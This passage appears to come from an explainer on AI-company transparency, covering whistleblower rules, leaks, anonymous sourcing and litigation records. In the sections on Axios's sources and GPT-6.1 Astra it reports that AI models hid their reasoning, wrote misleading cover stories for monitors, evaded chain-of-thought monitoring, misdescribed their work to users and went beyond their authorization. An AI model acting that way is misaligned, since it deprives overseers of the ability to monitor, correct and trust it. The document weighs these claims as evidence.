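Departing employees may also be bound by agreements they have signed. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to share confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. AI companies also pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar units), which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. While a company is private, employees can usually sell their equity only when the company arranges a sale. Someone who has left may therefore still depend on the company for much of what they earned there.

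### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he risked losing nearly $2 million. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no concerns from one who had promised not to criticize the company.

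Vox exposed the terms that month. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but the threat could still have deterred anyone unwilling to risk their equity from speaking out. The company removed the clause from its exit documents, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released them from non-disparagement obligations unless those obligations were mutual. Those released could criticise OpenAI but still could not disclose its confidential information.

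In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to make four commitments:

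- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested pay because of such criticism;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The commitment on publishing confidential information is the most demanding for a company, because employees would partly decide for themselves when the other processes had failed. The signatories accepted, however, that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

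In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. American securities rules prohibit companies from obstructing people who want to contact the commission. The alleged offence was in the agreements themselves, so the complaint did not need to show that any model was dangerous. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

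OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2025 that no other company it graded had published a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff report breaches anonymously and not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Outsiders can compare these promises, but they cannot see how many employees use the internal channels or what managers do with the reports.

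### Protections in California, Europe and Congress

The table compares the protections in California and the European Union with those in a bill before the US Congress. All three cover people who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

| | California: SB 53 and the Labor Code | EU Whistleblower Directive | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
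| Who can report | Any employee, for violations of the law; only "covered employees", for catastrophic risks | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of the law; a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
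| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues able to investigate; other state agencies for violations of the law | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and colleagues able to act |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees; state fines of up to $10,000 | Set by national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
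| Status in November 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |

SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI considers this definition unclear. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only a few members of the safety team. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections. This matters because developers often hire contractors to attack their models and run safety tests. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" provisions and found the final text disappointing. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators either, so METR and Apollo must rely on the terms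 they negotiate.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. According to FindLaw's text of the law, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could bring a warning to senior leaders even if a manager wanted to suppress it. But a company can often guess who wrote a report if few people knew the facts, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the author. Employees can use the channel for any concern they report in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company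 identified and punished them.

If a case reaches court, SB 53 favours the employee, who must show only that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The threat of damages probably deters companies more than the state fine does.

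The European directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees can also report directly to an authority. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can stay anonymous and answer the office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not specifically cover breaches of the AI Act, so people who reported them had no clear protection.

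European law also protects some people who go public, for instance if an authority failed to act on their report in time or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. Neither SB 53 nor the American bill expressly protects public disclosure. The bill would therefore have been of limited help to Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public, but it would have prevented OpenAI from using a contract to take away his right to inform the government.

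Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley sought unanimous consent in late September to speed up the original bill, which was still pending on 5 November.

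A draft House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, also includes whistleblower protections. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, the bill would override state laws on model development for three years. Employees in California can now report violations of certain duties, and the bill could remove some of those duties, depending on its final wording.

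### An engineer and a skipped test

Suppose an engineer learns that her company has started using a new model internally without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but she does not know what the test would have found.

In California, whether an employee can report a skipped test depends largely on the company's safety framework, which must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains. If the framework promises the test before internal use, skipping it breaks the law, and any employee can report the violation to the Attorney General or another government agency. If the framework promises testing only where the company considers it appropriate, the employee may have no violation to report. To report the danger itself, she would have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific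 and substantial danger.

An employee who reports that her company didn't run a safety test has weak evidence of danger, because the model might be harmless. Her position would be stronger if an earlier model had come close to a dangerous level, or if the company had falsely claimed to have run the test, since SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The incentive not to test that Polinsky and Shavell described for companies also affects employees, because a company that doesn't test leaves its staff with less evidence to justify a protected report.

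Even a protected report might achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

In New York, the RAISE Act would not help the engineer, but the state's general whistleblower law could be more useful to her than SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the general law covers dangers to public health and safety as well as legal violations, applies to contractors, and has no 50-death threshold. She would still need a reason to think the untested model was dangerous.

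In Europe, an employee would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act, and it is still uncertain whether the Act covers purely internal models. An employee in California could probably send a report to the AI Office, but national laws based on the European directive are unlikely to protect her job there.

The American bill would not automatically cover her either. No federal law requires the test, so she would have to argue that skipping it was a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. That argument is reasonable if the company already had warning signs, but otherwise weak. Sayidali and colleagues rightly consider the bill broader than SB 53, since it has no threshold of deaths or damage. But a standard based on danger works badly when the complaint is that the company did not check for danger. A law could deal with this by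 protecting employees who report that their company skipped, altered or misreported a safety test, whatever the test would have found.

American securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report that investors have been misled, and Anthropic is now listed. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it ran a test on a model before using it internally, an employee could report the statement without having to show that the model was dangerous.

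### What happened to employees who objected

Retaliation is hard to prove when a company gives another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will notice.

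That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

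OpenAI and the three employees it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI says that they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). They told the *Journal* that they had never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

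SB 53 can protect an employee who warns a manager about a catastrophic risk, but not one who tells an outside researcher. If the three researchers could show that their internal warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them over the messages anyway. The use of disappearing messages makes this harder for outsiders to judge, because the researchers could have been hiding a leak of trade secrets or could have feared being dismissed for raising concerns.

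Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the evidence from OpenAI's investigation is not public, so the case cannot settle that argument. But it shows that a company can investigate, judge and dismiss employees who might report on it, and that no outsider reviews the decision unless those employees sue.

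*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. They also asked him to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. If they meant the pause in training its most capable models, OpenAI had ended it a month earlier.

Outsiders cannot yet know how many employees have used SB 53's protections, because the law keeps their reports out of California's public records. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the details.

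### New facts and opinions

Employees have also spoken publicly under their own names. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers publicly leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026. Such statements get a lot of attention, but most contain little new information about models or safety practices.

| Statement | New facts | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI's exit terms put vested equity at risk | The public needed a warning about the technology |
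| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Broad confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from voicing concerns | Companies should make the four commitments |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies supported it | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Nothing about a particular model or test | Those who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |
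| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | They had warned OpenAI about possible designs that could be harder to control | OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to close a channel to outside oversight |

Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, made his statement when he resigned from Anthropic. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed with him. Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is partly factual, and Hubinger's support makes it more credible. But two people's statements don't show how common the belief is, and neither person gave outsiders a test result or incident to examine. The July statement is better evidence of how widespread concern is among employees, although people could support its request while holding many different views of how dangerous AI is.

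Confidentiality agreements help explain why employees share so few facts. Someone who describes a failed safety test may disclose a trade secret, while someone who says that AI could kill everyone usually does not. Relaxing non-disparagement terms lets people give opinions, but outsiders still lack the evidence behind them.

Opinions can still put pressure on a company or government. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear losing staff and recruits who conclude that the companies are behaving badly. OpenAI's quick retreat over its exit agreements fits this argument, though its dismissals in 2026 suggest that the fear has limits. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) links growing alarm about AI with Coxon's resignation. Senators were then discussing whether to let the commerce secretary make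 developers prove they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Leaders of large AI companies had also just called for a slower pace, so it is hard to say how much Coxon contributed.

In November 2026, after anonymous employees told Axios that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, Representative Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees" (International Business Times UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). An employee in California who told him privately might not be protected. SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI warns that this may not include members of Congress. Grassley's bill explicitly includes them.

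## Leaks and anonymous accounts in the press

Employees who don't want to speak publicly can talk to a journalist anonymously or pass on a document, though SB 53 would not protect them for doing so. Companies also expose files by accident. In each case, readers need to know whether the material is genuine, who chose the parts they see, and why.

### The exposed draft about Claude Mythos

On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as its most powerful model and warned that it posed serious cybersecurity risks. The company blamed human error in setting up its web publishing software, and confirmed that it was testing a new model with some customers.

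That confirmation established that the draft was genuine. Nobody had released the files to make a point, so motive was not a concern either. Selection was a bigger problem, because Fortune's journalists chose which files to write about, and a system for publishing web pages is unlikely to contain records of failed safety tests.

Anthropic officially announced the model 12 days later, on 7 April, and the announcement confirmed the draft. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had no plans to make the model generally available and instead gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

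Since Anthropic wrote both documents, their agreement shows only that the draft reflected the company's view. The official version contained better evidence. It described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the full description, which is a short code computed from the text that comes out different if the text changes. Once the company releases a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written that description by 7 April. The hash cannot show whether the model or a person found the flaw.

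The public got 12 days' notice of an announcement Anthropic was already preparing. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April, so some large companies probably knew about the model before Fortune's readers did.

### Documents passed to journalists

A leaked document can show that a company deliberately allowed something that outsiders would otherwise take for a mistake. In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Someone testing the chatbots could have come across such a conversation with no way of knowing that Meta's staff had approved rules permitting it.

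Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Within days Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. OpenAI had changed its exit agreements after Vox published the terms in 2024. In both cases the company could hardly dispute the contents of its own document, so the argument quickly moved on to what the company should do.

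Readers still depend on the leaker and the journalist for context. A leaker might pass on a harsh memo and leave out the reply that corrected it, and journalists usually publish only extracts, to protect the source. A report is more reliable if the journalist has seen the whole document, knows whether it was a draft or a rule in force, and has asked the company about specific passages. Even a complete rulebook is limited evidence. Meta's showed what its chatbots were allowed to do, but not how often they did it or how many children were affected.

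The leaker's motive matters less for a document than for an interview. A policy leaked by an employee with a grudge can still be genuine, though the grudge could affect which policy the employee chose to leak.

### What Axios' sources claimed

Mills's Axios article of 24 November 2026 on Anthropic and OpenAI draws on more than two dozen people. They may not all be employees, since she attributes part of her account to sources both inside and outside the companies. She does not say how many came from each company or what jobs they held.

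Her sources made four fairly specific claims, which outsiders can compare with public evidence.

| Claim | Public evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Strong for mathematics, weaker for other fields |
| The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests | Known intrusions fit the claim, but nobody outside knows how often containment fails |
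| The most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for their monitors | OpenAI has reported related but milder findings about released models |
| People are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones | Neither company has announced either step across its future models |

The evidence on mathematics is strong because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

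The claim about hidden reasoning is harder to assess because Mills does not identify the models or tests involved. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also found that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. These findings make the sources' claim more plausible, but the ability to evade a monitor in a test does not show that a model has tried to deceive one during ordinary work.

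The rest of the article is closer to general alarm. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profits first. One researcher predicted that future models smarter than people would be able to trick them, but Mills notes that internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Her headline calls the models too powerful "to ever release", although some of her sources think the problem is fixable.

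### How the companies replied

Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The only new fact the spokesperson gave was that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

OpenAI had already described some of the safety requirements its spokesperson cited. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026), the company wrote in a post on 18 November that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and held models back when it needed more time.

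Neither published reply addresses the claims about hidden reasoning or failed containment. IBTimes UK also notes that the article contains no response from executives to the charge that they might put profits first. Axios quoted only part of Anthropic's statement, so readers cannot tell whether the company avoided these subjects or Axios left out its answers.

Both companies continued to release other models. Exame reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol a week before the article was published, and began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation the day before. These launches do not contradict the sources' concern, which was about more powerful systems that were still internal.

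### Weighing anonymous sources

Two dozen sources make a claim more credible only if they learned what they know separately. If they all read the same internal message about a model hiding its reasoning, they provide one observation, which is much weaker evidence than six people seeing it happen in six different tests. A journalist can often ask sources how they learned something and tell readers without naming anyone. Mills says some of her sources have "direct knowledge" of what releasing the models would mean, but does not say who saw the test results themselves.

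Infobae, Exame, IBTimes UK and Business Today all covered the article, but they relied on Mills for the anonymous claims about unreleased models, so their coverage adds little support for those claims. Details can also change when other outlets repeat a story. Business Today's headline puts "Stop training new models" in quotation marks, as if employees had said it, but the phrase is Mills's summary of what some insiders think.

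The sources' motives are unclear. Anthropic had gone public only days earlier, and employees who own shares could lose money if alarm pushed the price down. IBTimes UK reports that the shares first fell below their offer price in premarket trading that day, though nothing shows that the article caused this. A warning is more credible when it could cost the speaker money, but the claim that a company has an astonishingly powerful model could also attract investors.

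Some of what the sources said also matched their employers' public position. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for limits on development. According to Infobae, he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among the 1,386 people who signed the July statement on pacing AI development. Employees who tell a journalist that AI is becoming dangerous may therefore be supporting their company's policy campaign. That would not explain the accusation that executives are out of touch, because no company would want its staff to spread it.

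Anonymity can also let people be more candid. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, says that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press while expressing fear in private. If he is right, named interviews understate how worried insiders are. Named interviews would still be better evidence than anonymous ones for a particular fact, because readers can judge how the speaker could know it.

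Outsiders can also check whether earlier accounts proved accurate. Unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over outside evaluators. They were right about evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, who need approval to publish, but wrong or out of date about METR.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model revealed far less of its reasoning than other frontier models, according to a news aggregator's summary, AInauten's *Researchers fear safety disaster ahead of OpenAI's Astra release*. OpenAI later found that Astra had more control over its visible reasoning, which is consistent with that report but measures something slightly different. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, so the evidence was more mixed than the researchers' fears suggested.

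These two examples are too few to establish how reliable anonymous accounts are. Outsiders also hear more about accounts that later events confirm, because the evidence that would disprove a false claim about a secret model may never become public.

### A named source on GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, is a useful comparison because its main source spoke on the record. Mint reproduced the report as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor had been about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went beyond its instructions more often, sometimes reaching for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

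Other outlets' coverage made the story look more like a leak. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which carries the Reuters version, says that OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. But it also cites Jain's interview, so OpenAI had already given its account to the Journal. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision the same day.

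Jain told outsiders more about one model's faults than Mills's two dozen sources did. She named the model and described what it did wrong, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to contradict her later. But her account was selective. She gave the Journal no test scores showing how much worse the model had become, and the story presented OpenAI as cautious the day before its annual developer conference.

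OpenAI's later explanation was consistent with hers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. Both accounts came from OpenAI, so neither independently confirms the other. The decision was about a public launch, so it left open whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model.

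### The costs of leaks

A leak could give rivals a training method or help an attacker get past a company's defences. The disclosures described here contained nothing as useful as model weights or a working attack, and there is no public evidence that any of them caused a security breach. Anthropic's official announcement revealed more about Mythos than the exposed draft did. OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking details of model designs, which would be more serious, but it has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot estimate the harm.

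Leaks can also damage trust inside a company. After OpenAI's security team asked those researchers to unlock their personal phones, colleagues had reason to be careful about what they wrote and to whom. That could make staff less willing to discuss safety problems frankly, even with one another. But this is a single disputed case, and nobody has published data comparing how staff behaved before and after it.

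Companies can respond to leaks by letting fewer people see sensitive information. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see important algorithms and new products. The company was worried about foreign spies and rivals copying its work, so this is evidence that developers limit internal access to information, but not that press leaks cause them to do so.

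Restricting employees' access to internal information could make later warnings less likely, whatever the company's reason for doing it. Suppose 200 employees can read a report on a failed safety test. If the company cuts that number to eight, fewer people could notice that managers have ignored the result, and anyone who tells a journalist is one of eight suspects. Companies could reduce this problem by restricting details of model design separately from safety results, so that employees without access to the training method could still learn that a model had failed a test.

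## Internal records obtained through lawsuits and official investigations

A company must hand over a report on a failed safety test if a court orders it to, even if most of its employees were not allowed to read the report. In a lawsuit, the opposing side chooses which records to request, but they must be relevant to the claims in the case. Most of the records it receives never become public.

### How discovery works

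An American lawsuit goes through roughly these steps, though some of them overlap.

| Step | What happens | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues that the case would fail even if the plaintiff's factual claims were true | The complaint, the arguments and the ruling, but few internal records |
| Document requests | Each side asks for relevant emails, files and data | Only the disputes that reach a judge |
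| Depositions | Lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial | Nothing, until someone files a transcript |
| Privilege | Each side may withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice | Only the disputes that reach a judge |
| Protective order | The judge limits who may read confidential material and what they may do with it | The order, but not the material |
| Sealing and unsealing | A party that files a record must justify keeping it secret; journalists and others can ask the judge to unseal it | Whatever the judge leaves open, often with redactions |
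| Trial | The judge decides which exhibits and testimony the jury may consider | Most of that evidence |
| Settlement | The parties end the case on agreed terms | Often not even the terms; records that nobody filed usually stay private |

Outsiders learn little from a lawsuit that is dismissed early. On 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets.

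Discovery can also expose the company that sues. HNGN's *Judge Denies xAI Bid to Block Access to Musk Emails* (2026) reports that in xAI's antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI, a judge ruled that Elon Musk's emails at Tesla and SpaceX were open to discovery.

Legal privilege and protective orders keep much of this information from the public. If a company has its lawyers investigate an incident, it may be able to withhold much of their analysis, though not the underlying logs. Under a typical protective order, a plaintiff's lawyer who reads an alarming test result may use it only in the case, and could not warn a journalist, or usually even a regulator, without permission.

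Records that do become public can take months to appear. Musk gave a deposition in September 2025 in his case against OpenAI. The Indian Express's *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* reports that the transcript came out only shortly before the trial in April 2026. Before the trial, the two sides argued over which deposition excerpts the jury could hear, according to Qazinform's *Musk and Altman update evidence as OpenAI court battle intensifies*.

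### What Musk v. OpenAI made public

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle* reports that thousands of pages of internal documents had become public by the time the court chose a jury. In a 2017 diary entry, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon".

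Most of this material concerns money and control. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* lists emails from OpenAI's founders about what to name the organisation, and others in which Microsoft's chief technology officer doubted that artificial general intelligence was near. The documents are useful for studying OpenAI's history but contain little information about how dangerous its models were.

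The testimony about OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release, is more useful. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had claimed three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the board when only one had, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the board's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether he was telling the truth. Big Technology identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, about two and a half years before the public heard Murati's testimony.

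Keach Hagey had reported very similar episodes in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. The trial added named witnesses who could be punished for lying, and their testimony supported the earlier reporting. They were hardly neutral, since McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and Murati now runs a competing company. Their testimony also concerned whether reviews took place, and did not establish what a review of the other models would have found.

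On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* (The Free Press Journal) reports that Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that he would have difficulty because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact, according to *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (The Daily Record, 2026). Outsiders can keep using the exhibits whatever happens on appeal.

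### Training data in the authors' cases

Authors who sued Meta and Anthropic uncovered something developers rarely disclose, which is where their training data came from.

In January 2025, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit authors filed in 2023, unsealed internal Meta records. According to one memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen, an online library of pirated books, after someone raised the question with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had asked to keep much of the material sealed, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect sensitive business information. In June 2025 he ruled for Meta on its use of the books for training, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The ruling left open a narrower claim that Meta had shared pirated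 files while downloading them.

The most important facts in *Bartz v. Anthropic* came out in a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup. He wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. He held that training on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion later that year, before a trial could reveal more facts.

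These records cover what copyright lawyers needed to know, and a safety researcher would have asked different questions. For example, knowing that a model was trained on pirated novels does not help anyone judge whether its developer filtered out papers on dangerous pathogens. But the cases show that outsiders can inspect training data without publishing it. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let authors' lawyers examine its training data in a secure room on a computer without internet access. A regulator could ask for the same arrangement.

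### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles. The case is now part of a group of 16 copyright suits. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversation logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

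On 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million conversations. The magistrate judge had found that even conversations containing none of the publishers' text were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought that the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected it.

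Researchers who study how chatbots affect people's judgement have complained that they cannot get records of real conversations. A de-identified sample of 20 million conversations now exists, but the protective order prevents these researchers from accessing it.

The publishers have since accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes their request for sanctions. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. If the publishers are right, a company can frustrate discovery for years even when its opponents are well-funded and know roughly what to ask for.

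Some internal messages have also become public. In *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Because this is a company document, it is much better evidence of what OpenAI's managers believed than the publishers' claims are, but it isn't a finding that OpenAI broke the law. The US government sided with OpenAI in September 2026 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*). In early November, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

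### Lawsuits over deaths

The wrongful-death suits bear most directly on whether a developer tested its product properly. Families often already have the user's conversations with the model, but they lack the company's records of which tests the model failed, who knew, and why it launched when it did.

Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice. She alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times and that the company never alerted anyone. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that OpenAI already faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding. Plaintiffs in earlier suits allege that in 2024 the company cut months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch a day before a Google announcement.

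The lawyers wrote their complaints before they could demand any internal records, so that last allegation, about the one-week test, did not come from discovery. The Washington Post had reported the test in July 2024. The test plans and messages from that week would be far better evidence, and the families will presumably request them early.

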